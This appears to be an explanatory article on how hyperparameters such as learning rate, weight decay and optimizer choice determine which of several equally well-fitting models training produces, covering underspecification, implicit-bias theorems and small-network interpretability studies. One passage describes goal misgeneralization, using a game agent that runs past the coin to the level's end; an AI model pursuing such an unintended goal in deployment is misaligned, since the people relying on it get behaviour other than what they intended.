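# Hyperparameters as undocumented choices between models that fit the training data equally well

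## Why the same data can produce different models

A hyperparameter is a setting that a developer chooses before or during the training of a machine-learning model, such as the size of each learning step. The model does not learn it from the data. Developers mostly choose hyperparameters to make training fast and stable, but many different models can usually fit the same training data equally well, and hyperparameters also help determine which one training produces. These models can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

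### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the examples. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text, and the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

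At each step, the computer uses a batch of examples to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves the parameters in the direction opposite the gradient. In the simplest version, θ_new = θ_old − η·g, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is the learning rate.

A low training loss is weak evidence of learning because a large network can memorise its examples, so developers keep some data out of training and score the model on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI's scores for 13 of its models on one fixed held-out set taken from the company's own code. In most research, the held-out examples are a random sample from the same source as the training data. An ordinary held-out test therefore doesn't measure how the model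 performs on data from a different source or situation, which is called "out of distribution".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which language models go through this process. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a "base model". Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. Each stage has its own settings, and each later stage starts from the model the previous one produced.

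These are the settings that matter most here:

- The *learning rate* sets how far each update moves the parameters.
- The *schedule* changes the learning rate over the run, usually raising it from zero at the start and lowering it towards the end.
- The *batch size* is the number of examples behind each update. Small batches give noisier gradients.
- *Weight decay* steadily shrinks the parameters, and so favours solutions with small ones.
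- A *KL penalty* is a training term that punishes a model for giving different output probabilities from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The weight of the penalty is the hyperparameter.
- *LoRA* is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small added set of parameters and leaves the original ones alone. Its *rank* sets the size of the added set.
- The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data.

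The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, is a setting too. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the subtraction above, with the gradient taken from a random batch. Adam uses running averages of past gradients and their squares to give each parameter its own step size, and AdamW is a version that applies weight decay separately. Muon treats each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that no direction within the matrix dominates. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a 2025 guide from Hugging Face, which publishes open models and training software, found that the language models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were trained with Muon and nearly all others with AdamW. The guide calls it an open question whether Muon gives models capabilities that the loss does not reveal.

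### Two cues that always agree

*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes a collection of labelled photographs in which every bird appears in nature and every car appears in a city. A model can label these pictures by the shape of the object or by the background. Both rules are right on every training image and on held-out images from the same collection. For a photograph of a bird in a street, however, the shape rule gives "bird" and the background rule gives "car", and nothing in the data favours either answer. People know that the labels refer to objects, but that knowledge is not in the training set. A general preference for shape would not settle the matter either, because, as Teney and colleagues point out, colour or texture is the better guide for traffic signs and some medical images.

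Underspecification is the condition in which one training procedure can return many models with equally good held-out scores that differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. Their simplest demonstration is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

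dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − I/D,

where β is the transmission rate, D the average number of days a person stays infectious, S the number still susceptible and N the population. Early on nearly everyone is susceptible, S/N is close to 1, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data fix that difference and nothing else. A disease with β = 1.25 and D = 1 grows at 0.25 a day, and so does one with β = 0.3 and D = 20. Yet the equations put the peak at about 2 percent of the population infected at once in the first case and about 53 percent in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data by gradient descent and got fits that were identical on the observed days, with predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which forecast came out depended on the value at which they started D.

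The fits were equal in that case, though a model with two parameters can only show that the effect is possible. In a more familiar kind of failure, the fits are not equal. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The ink carried real information about the label, so a model that used it would score better on held-out images than one that ignored it, and a developer would have to change the data to fix the problem.

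Underspecification alone does not show that hyperparameters matter, because every reasonable run might settle on the same cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy dataset of stars and moons in which shape, number of white pixels and position all predict the label; a standard network learned position. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes a general tendency for networks to learn simpler cues first. If that tendency held under all the settings a developer would seriously consider, the choice among them would change little. To find out, researchers have to vary a setting and test the resulting models on inputs for which the cues predict different labels. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) provides such inputs. Colour, shape and scale predict the same label throughout its training set but different labels in its test images, so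 a model's answers show which cue it uses.

### Three meanings of "equivalent"

Researchers who call two models equivalent may mean that the models have the same training loss, the same held-out scores, or the same outputs on every tested input, and each meaning raises a different concern.

When two models have equal training loss, the training objective favours neither, so something else determined which one training produced. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists the implicit preference imposed by a training algorithm among the organising questions of deep learning theory. This preference, usually called implicit bias, is the procedure's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, without any explicit penalty. Arguments that training cannot distinguish an intended goal from an unintended one rely on "equally well" meaning equal training loss.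 Equal training loss is a weak warning about any particular model, because one of the two may have memorised its examples, which an ordinary held-out test would catch.

Two models with equal held-out scores both pass the developer's usual check, so the difference between them appears only in deployment. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies scored 75.9 percent on held-out images, with a spread of about a tenth of a point. Such scores are averages, so two classifiers that are each right 90 percent of the time can be wrong about different pictures, even on ordinary data. A language model's loss is also an average, taken over tokens. This has some practical importance now that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), has proposed using loss to compare models from different developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

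Saying that models perform equally well also requires a tolerance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examined sets of 50 medical-image models whose measured accuracy differed by up to 16 percent, yet statistical tests gave no evidence that their true accuracy differed. Finding no evidence of a difference on a limited test set is a much looser standard than requiring scores to fall within a tenth of a point. A matched comparison compares models whose loss or score is equal within a stated tolerance. It is informative only if the tolerance is tight enough that the remaining gap could not explain the difference in behaviour.

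Models can also match on every tested input and still work differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour. The researchers could check every input, and both networks produced the same picture of a skull. The network from an open-ended evolutionary search had an orderly internal structure, while the one trained with SGD split the same information into redundant, tangled pieces. When the researchers varied individual weights, the evolved network's picture changed in far more meaningful ways. Further training could take two such models in different directions, though Kumar and colleagues argue for this effect more than they measure it. They also compared two search methods, which is a bigger change than a new value for one setting.

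In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) vary the optimizer, which is closer to a hyperparameter. They trained a small network on three variants of a digit-recognition task in sequence, starting from the same initial parameters with each of three optimizers (SGD, AdamW and Shampoo). The Shampoo network ended with a more compact internal representation and did better across the three tasks, which they attributed to less forgetting. They tuned each optimizer separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each task, so they did not hold the losses equal.

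Nobody can list every possible input to a language model, so two models that agree on every tested input may still behave differently on others. They may also respond differently to later training.

### Breaking a tie and changing the fit

A hyperparameter can affect which of several equally well-fitting solutions training reaches, or it can change how well the model fits. Hugging Face's guide describes training a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens at four learning rates. At 0.05, the loss rose sharply early on and never recovered. At 0.0001, training was stable but slow. The runs at 0.0005 and 0.005 converged better and performed comparably. Failed training is enough to explain any odd behavior in the 0.05 model. Only the middle two runs, whose learning rates differ tenfold, may be a case of different models that fit equally well.

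Weight decay can select among models that fit the training data equally well or change how well the model fits, depending on its strength. Under plain SGD, it amounts to minimising L(θ) + λ‖θ‖² instead of the loss L(θ) alone, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ is the strength of the decay. When λ is tiny, the extra term barely changes the fit and favours solutions with small parameters among those that fit best. When λ is large, the minimum moves to parameter values where L is higher. A KL penalty generally changes the fit, since keeping the model near the reference reduces the reward it achieves. A low LoRA rank may rule out the best fit, while a higher one may allow several good fits. Changing the seed usually comes closest to only selecting among equally good fits.

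Optimizers are harder to classify because the choice of optimizer can affect both how well a model fits the training data and which of several equally good fits it reaches. Pascanu and colleagues contrast neural networks with models whose loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point. On a bowl-shaped loss, every optimizer that works reaches the same point, and only the speed differs. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers can end at different ones. But real runs stop after a fixed budget, so a faster optimizer also tends to finish with a lower loss. Unless researchers compare models at the same loss, they can't tell whether a difference in behaviour came from a better fit or from a different choice among equally good fits.

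### From predictions to goals

A system trained to act rather than predict can stay competent in new situations but pursue a goal other than the intended one, which is called goal misgeneralization. For example, an agent trained on a video game in which the coin is always at the end of the level may learn to run to the end of the level, and then run skilfully past the coin when it is somewhere else.

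In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. They attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not the model represents that goal internally. They also trace the problem to underspecification, since two sets of parameters can both do well in training but behave differently at test time. Which set emerges depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in preferences among solutions) and on chance, such as the random initial parameters. They do not mention the learning rate or weight decay, and whether such settings affect the goals a model pursues, as well as the visual cues it uses, is an empirical question.

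Developers also have to decide what to record about their settings and how to justify them. D'Amour and colleagues warn that choices made for convenience, such as initialisation schemes and step-size schedules, can determine how a model behaves in the real world. Such choices are common. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* presents the optimizer, learning rate, weight decay and schedule as single lines in a configuration, and recommends the default optimizer and schedule as a starting point for most fine-tuning. The company's training guide says that a published learning rate may be one that somebody picked early in development and never revisited. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that results from a single seed remain common, despite evidence that a different seed can reverse a conclusion. Recording a setting's value takes one line, but justifying it is more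 work because the developer needs some idea of what the other reasonable values would have produced.

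## What mathematics says about which solution is chosen

In a model small enough to solve by hand, many solutions can have exactly the same loss, so no difference between them can be due to a better fit to the training data.

### One equation with two unknowns

Suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output for an input x = (x₁, x₂) is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training set has one example, the input (1, 2) with target output 5. The loss is the squared error, L(w) = (w·x − 5)², which is zero for every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. All the points on this line fit the training data equally well.

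If gradient descent starts at w = (0, 0), the weights always have the form (c, 2c), because the gradient, 2(w·x − 5)·(1, 2), is a multiple of the input (1, 2). These weights give the output c + 4c = 5c, which equals 5 only when c = 1, so the run ends at (1, 2). This is also the exact fit with the smallest squared norm, because every exact fit can be written as (1, 2) + t·(2, −1), and its squared norm is 5 + 5t², which is smallest when t = 0.

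Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient entry. While the output is below 5, both entries are negative, so both weights rise by the same amount. The weights therefore have the form (c, c), which gives an output of 3c and an exact fit at (5/3, 5/3). The learning rate has to shrink towards the end, or the weights oscillate around the fit. No exact fit has a smaller largest weight, because if neither weight exceeds m in size, the output cannot exceed 3m, so m must be at least 5/3 for the output to reach 5.

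Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry, which here is always w₂, so w₁ stays at 0 and w₂ grows to 2.5. Of all the solutions that fit the data, this one has the smallest sum of absolute values, because a unit of w₂ adds twice as much to the output as a unit of w₁.

| Method | Solution | Squared norm | Largest weight | Sum of absolute values | Output for (3, −1) |
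|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 5.56 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 6.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

The three models agree on (2, 4) and on every other multiple of the training input. They disagree on (3, −1) because it has a component along (2, −1), the direction the training example gives no information about.

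Full Adam reaches the same point as sign descent here. It divides its average of past gradients by the square root of its average of their squares. The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, which doubles both the top and the bottom of that fraction, so the two weights move equally (ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, study a version that replaces the square root with an adjustable power p. Setting p to 0 gives an update like SGD with momentum, and ½ gives Adam. In the two-weight model, p = ¼ leads to (1.31, 1.85) and an output of 2.07 for (3, −1), so changing p alone moves the solution along the line.

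Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved that if plain gradient descent on a linear model with squared error fits the training data exactly, it finds the solution nearest its starting point. The learning rate and batch size don't affect which solution it finds, and neither does momentum if the run starts at zero.

That independence can fail with other optimizers. Gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent are all forms of steepest descent, but they measure the length of a step by ordinary distance, the largest entry and the sum of absolute values, respectively. With one training example, each ends at the exact fit that is smallest by its own measure. Gunasekar and colleagues show that this does not hold for steepest descent in general. In their counterexample, which has two examples and three weights and uses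 another measure of length, the end point depends on the learning rate and is not the smallest exact fit even as the learning rate goes to zero. They also ran natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient according to the current weights, on the input (1, 2) with target 1, and found that different learning rates led to different exact fits.

### The kind of penalty and its strength

With weight decay, SGD here minimises (w·x − 5)² + λ‖w‖². At the minimum the gradient is zero:

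2(w·x − 5)x + 2λw = 0.

So w must be a multiple of x, say w = c·x. Since x·x = 5, the condition becomes 5c − 5 + λc = 0, which gives

w = 5x/(5 + λ).

With λ = 1 the weights are (0.83, 1.67) and the output is 4.17 instead of 5. With λ = 0.01 they are (0.998, 1.996), and as λ shrinks to zero they approach (1, 2).

The strength of the penalty doesn't change how exact fits rank. Their loss is zero, so a penalty on the sum of squares gives the three solutions in the table totals of 5λ, 5.56λ and 6.25λ, and (1, 2) has the lowest for every positive λ. A penalty on the sum of absolute values gives totals of 3λ, 3.33λ and 2.5λ, so (0, 2.5) has the lowest for every positive λ. At λ = 0.01, the output on the new input is about 1.0 with the first penalty and −2.5 with the second. Cutting either penalty to a tenth of that strength changes the output by less than 0.002.

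The penalty strength λ matters when the losses differ. The weights (0.9, 1.8) miss the target by 0.5, for a loss of 0.25, but their squared norm is 4.05, compared with 5 for (1, 2). Their loss plus penalty is lower than that of (1, 2) when λ is above about 0.26 and higher when λ is below that.

The strength of weight decay also matters when training stops early. Suppose the random initial weights are (2, −1). Without decay, gradient descent goes to the nearest exact fit, (3, 1), and outputs 8 for the new input. Decay multiplies the part of the weights along (2, −1) by 1 − 2ηλ at each step. With η = 0.05 and 1,000 steps, λ = 0.1 removes almost all of that part, and the output for the new input is 0.98. With λ = 0.01, 37 percent of it remains and the output is 3.57. Both runs come within 0.1 of the training target. With more steps, the weaker decay would have reached nearly the same solution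 as the stronger one.

AdamW applies decay separately from the gradient step, so the decay does not act as a squared penalty. In the simplified sign version, the gradient step moves a weight by at most η, while decay shrinks it by ηλ times its size. Decay matches the largest gradient step at size 1/λ, so a weight that starts below that size never exceeds it. In the two-weight model, λ = 0.1 allows weights up to 10, and a run from zero still ends at (5/3, 5/3), which fits the data. With λ = 1, neither weight can exceed 1, and the run stops at (1, 1) with an output of 3. The run no longer fits the data once λ exceeds 0.6, because the limit 1/λ is then below 5/3. Copying a decay value from an SGD configuration into an AdamW one therefore changes the kind of constraint, even though the number stays the same.

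### Classification and margins

When a linear model separates two classes perfectly, the usual classification loss, logistic loss, has no minimum. On a positive example it is log(1 + e^(−w·x)), which keeps falling as the weights grow. The weights therefore grow without limit and only their direction converges, which is enough to determine the classifier's decisions.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights converges to the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Their theorem covers linear models trained on linearly separable data by full-batch gradient descent, using a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss, and a learning rate below a bound that depends on the data. Under these conditions, neither the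 learning rate nor the starting point affects the final direction. As the weights grow, each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially with its margin, so the examples nearest the boundary come to supply almost all of the gradient, and the final direction is a combination of those examples alone.

The guess that was wrong for squared error is right for classification. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent on a linear classifier with exponential loss maximises the margin by its own measure of length, if the learning rate stays within a bound. If the only training example is (1, 2), with a positive label, the three methods in the table converge to the directions (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1). They give the new input (3, −1) scores of 1, 2 and −1, so coordinate descent classifies it as negative and the other two classify it as positive.

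The same theorem covers an idealised version of Muon. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) identifies the underlying method as steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. Muon keeps the directions of the gradient matrix but sets all its stretching factors to 1. For an input matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), sign descent raises all four weights equally, while Muon's rule raises only the two on the diagonal. Decoupled weight decay of strength λ keeps the weight matrix's spectral norm below 1/λ, by the argument given above for single weights. In practice, developers add momentum and random batches, which the theorem does not cover.

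It also does not cover every adaptive method. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, sums squared gradients without discounting old ones. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that these sums stay bounded even as the weights grow. The starting point and learning rate therefore still influence the final direction of the weights, however long training lasts.

Even where the limit does not depend on the settings, a real training run may be far from it. Under Soudry and colleagues' theorem, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the gap between the current and final directions shrinks only like 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but the gap only by half, so two classifiers can both have negligible loss and still point in noticeably different directions.

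Some of this extends to networks with several layers. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) recounts that gradient descent on a homogeneous network (one whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all its parameters are multiplied by c) converges to a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin. Those conditions are necessary for a maximum but don't guarantee one. *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026) describes a newer theorem that extends the margin result to steepest descent in other norms, for infinitely small steps.

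### How the learning rate rules solutions out

In the two-weight model, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the error w·x − 5 by 1 − 10η. With η = 0.05, the error halves at each step. With η = 0.19, the factor is −0.9, so the error changes sign but still shrinks. With η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and the error grows without limit. The 10 is the sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction, and the error shrinks only if η is below 2/10 = 0.2. More generally, gradient descent cannot settle at a solution whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, except by landing on it exactly.

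All exact fits in the linear model have the same sharpness, so the limit allows all of them or none. Sharpness varies between exact fits if we set w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and train u₁ and u₂ instead. The output's gradient is then (2u₁, 4u₂), and the sharpness at an exact fit is twice its squared length, or 8w₁ + 32w₂. Since w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, this equals 80 − 8w₁, so solutions with a larger w₁ are flatter.

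Both parameters start at 0.01. With a very small learning rate, w₂ grows much faster than w₁, and the run ends near (0.016, 2.49), where the output for (3, −1) is −2.4 and the sharpness is 79.9. With η = 0.029, the sharpness limit is 69, so the run cannot converge to that point. Any exact fit below the limit has w₁ of at least 1.38 and an output of at least 2.3 for (3, −1). The learning rate therefore changes the sign of the prediction, even though the data, the starting point and the final loss are the same.

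Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that networks usually reach this limit in practice. They trained image classifiers by full-batch gradient descent and measured the sharpness throughout. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value, while the loss fluctuated but fell over longer periods. When the steps were small enough that training never reached the limit, one network's sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. In another run, they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000, and the sharpness immediately began to climb again, so the higher learning rate had been holding it down.

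Cohen and colleagues derive a sharpness limit of (2 + 2β)/η for gradient descent with standard momentum, where η is the learning rate and β is the momentum setting. The common β of 0.9 allows solutions almost twice as sharp as without momentum. With small random batches, sharpness doesn't level off at a fixed value, though learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it. Cohen and colleagues did not hold final losses equal, and they did not know whether sharper solutions differed in any important way.

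Changing the optimizer also changes how sharpness should be measured. Islamov and colleagues defined a sharpness for each measure of length and found that it, too, rises to around 2/η. For the steepest-descent method related to sign descent, ordinary sharpness stayed well below the limit on a standard image dataset. The two-weight loss has a sharpness of 10 for gradient descent and 18 for this steepest-descent method. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) adds that, outside ordinary geometry, there may be no single limit, since different directions of approach to the same solution can become unstable at different learning rates. Ordinary sharpness is therefore a poor way to compare a model trained with Muon to one trained with SGD.

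*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) gives a counterexample to many researchers' suggestion that flat solutions generalise better, which would make a large learning rate the safer choice. Kamber and Parhi trained a linear recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, to predict the next item from 4, 8 or 16 steps of history. The network was large enough that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, and they trained each run until its loss was within about 0.0000001 of that minimum. They also proved that all the lowest-loss solutions make identical predictions up to the training length but can differ arbitrarily beyond it.

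All runs started from the same weights and differed only in learning rate. On sequences of 10,000 steps, the runs at the two lowest rates, 0.016 and 0.017, performed close to the best possible predictor. Every run with a learning rate high enough to reach the stability limit failed beyond the training length, in some cases with exponentially growing error. The failed runs had ended at the flatter solutions. This is about as close to an exact tie as an experiment can get, but the network was very simple and the data were synthetic. Kamber and Parhi note that in earlier work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, large learning rates helped with longer sequences. They also prove that rescaling two of the network's matrices in opposite directions can make a solution arbitrarily sharp without changing any prediction, so sharpness alone cannot determine how a model generalises.

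### Optimizer or architecture

Pascanu and colleagues argue from such effects that optimizers change solutions qualitatively, and that developers should choose them for the solutions they produce as well as for speed. In their view, the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those training can reach. One of their examples is an update rule that multiplies each parameter's gradient by a power of the parameter's size. Small parameters then barely move, and training ends with a few large weights and many near zero.

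In the two-weight model, the simplest such rule behaves like the squared parameters of the previous section. When both weights start at 0.0001 and the steps are very small, it also ends near (0.016, 2.49). Pascanu and colleagues consider the objection that there is no need to put the preference in the optimizer if rewriting the model has the same effect. They answer that some preferences are easier to express in the optimizer, and that a developer who fine-tunes a large pretrained model can no longer change its architecture but can still change the optimizer.

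The opposing view is that the choice of optimizer mostly doesn't matter. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise well occupy a much larger share of the parameter space than solutions that fit the training data but generalise badly, so almost any search will find a good one. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports an early experiment in which 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods each trained an image classifier that generalised far better than a linear model. Their results differed, but the paper attributes most of the shared success to the shape of the loss.

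In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) replaced the optimizer with a guess-and-check method that draws random parameters until one set classifies every training example correctly. On very small training sets, where this is feasible, the resulting networks had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. Chiang and colleagues conclude that generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimizer.

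*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews two related arguments. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like random sampling from the networks that fit the data, weighted by how often random initial parameters produce them. That argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinite width, and does not carry over directly to practical networks. Geiping and colleagues showed in 2022 that gradient descent without random batches can match SGD if the developer adds an explicit penalty. The penalty can therefore replace batch noise, but it is also a training setting.

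Peleg and Hein reported in 2024 that guess-and-check produced worse networks than SGD, and attributed the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues had handled initialisation and the loss. But in 2026 Yang and colleagues used a simulation method from physics and found that in many models the most common low-loss solutions generalised at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

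Pakman and colleagues noticed that the negative result came from at most 32 training examples and the positive ones from much larger sets. For small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, they estimated how many weight settings with perfect training accuracy had each level of test accuracy. Across three architectures and two datasets, with 30, 300 and 600 training images, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the number of images grew. This suggests the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, though 600 images is still a tiny training set.

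These experiments match the networks on training accuracy, not loss, and score them on held-out examples from the same source, so they don't test extrapolation. If guess-and-check draws the weights of the two-weight model from a standard normal distribution and keeps the near-exact fits, their outputs for (3, −1) average 1, the same as gradient descent's output, but have a standard deviation of about 3.1. A different distribution of guesses would give a different average. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as the training set, so volume is not a complete explanation. If the hypothesis is right about ordinary test scores, it explains why a developer can change optimizers without noticing a drop in them.

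### From simple models to large networks

The theorems show that a training setting can determine how a model behaves on new inputs without changing its training loss. They do not establish how large this effect is in a model with billions of parameters, and there are specific reasons they may not apply to models of that size.

Small changes to a model's form can change which solution gradient descent reaches. Squaring the parameters of the two-weight model moved the result from (1, 2) to nearly (0, 2.5), with the optimizer unchanged. Gunasekar and colleagues discuss a similar case, where writing a weight matrix as a product of two matrices leads gradient descent towards solutions of low rank if it starts close to zero and takes tiny steps. A transformer multiplies many matrices together and applies nonlinear functions between them, and nobody has derived the quantity that its training minimises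 among equally good fits. Zhao similarly warns that a theorem about very wide networks may explain why training converges but not how the network learns its features.

Exact ties are also less relevant to large language models. The proofs concern training runs that reach the lowest possible loss or approach it as training continues indefinitely. A pretraining run stops at a loss well above zero, and changing the learning rate or weight decay usually changes that loss slightly. The solution then depends on the strength of a penalty and the number of training steps, as well as the kind of penalty.

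Finally, a norm measures the size of a model's weights, but people worry about which rules a deployed model follows. In the two-weight model, we can work out what a small norm means for every input. For a network that classifies birds, no theorem determines whether the least-norm solution relies on the bird's shape or on the background.

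## Small networks trained on tasks with a known rule

When no theorem predicts which solution training will reach, researchers can train a small network on a task with a known rule, then compare the network's computation with that rule.

### Two ways to add around a circle

The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They trained each network on a random 80 percent of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and kept the runs that answered all the others correctly. They found that the networks used two main algorithms, which they called the Clock and the Pizza.

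Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. The number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets the angle between consecutive numbers.

The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplication because cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb. It scores each candidate answer c as cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

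The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points and finds which line through the centre it lies on. Pairs with the same sum share a line. On a twelve-hour face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line between 2 o'clock and 8 o'clock. This needs only absolute values, which the ordinary layers of a network compute easily. But 11 and 5 also add up to 4, and they sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line. The Pizza's score reflects this weakness:

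|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent. With three circles its accuracy was 91.4 percent, while a Clock network with three circles was still 100 percent accurate.

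To tell the algorithms apart automatically, Zhong and colleagues checked whether the score of the correct answer depended on the distance between a and b, as the Pizza formula implies. They also compared how the output responded to small changes in each number's representation. The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint of the two representations, which treats both numbers alike, so the two responses should be similar. They were 99 percent similar in the example Pizza network and 33 percent similar in the example Clock network.

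Adjusting the "attention rate" changed which algorithm the networks learned. Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how much each token draws on the others, and the rate sets the mix of ordinary attention and fixed, equal weights. High rates produced Clocks and low rates produced Pizzas, with a sharp boundary that was at a higher rate in wider networks. Attention rate and width are both part of the network's architecture. Zhong and colleagues kept the optimizer (AdamW), learning rate and weight decay the same in all these runs, so their experiment doesn't show whether those training settings matter. Chance played some part, since after several tries they also got a Pizza from a wide network with ordinary attention.

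### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks all implement the same abstract algorithm in different ways. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and remainder 2 when divided by 4, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons with the same spacing k narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and the overlap between several such sets leaves only the sum. The match with the theorem is only approximate, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

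A second reply, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), goes further and concludes that the Clock as originally described "does not occur naturally in practice". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 networks of each of four designs and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the Clock and Pizza designs differed by about 0.02, while each differed by about 0.1 from a plain network that adds the two representations. Their training settings differed from those of Zhong and colleagues, but they also examined two of the original networks and found that the supposed Clock had the same disc-shaped representation as the Pizza. The fourth design, which receives the two representations side by side instead of added together, formed a different shape, a torus. They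 count it as the same family because the disc is a flattened torus.

These replies seriously weaken the claim that small changes in settings produce different algorithms. Some differences in detail remain, so the number of solutions depends on how much detail the description includes. Extra detail is useful to a developer if it predicts a difference in behaviour. The networks that Zhong and colleagues compared give the same answer to every possible input, although nobody matched their losses. Any practical difference would have to show up elsewhere, such as in how the networks respond to damage or further training.

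### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured differences of this kind. They trained networks with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer to add modulo 31, using Adam with weight decay added to the gradient. In some runs they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in that layer had a gradient of the same size, without changing its direction. The data, initial parameters and other settings stayed the same.

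Both versions learned the same circle-based algorithm. Ordinary training concentrated it in the equivalent of about 154 neurons, and the modified training spread it over about 254. The two versions' training losses were within a few percent of each other, and their test accuracies were 99.8 and 97.6 percent.

The concentrated networks then learned subtraction in 640 passes through the data. The spread-out ones needed 1,540 passes, no fewer than networks starting from scratch. Much of the advantage came from spare neurons that the first task had left nearly unused, since removing them almost doubled the time the concentrated networks needed. The spread-out networks lost less accuracy when Sager and colleagues deleted neurons at random. The first section relied mostly on argument for the idea that two models with matching outputs could respond differently to further training. This experiment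 supports that idea, at least for very small networks.

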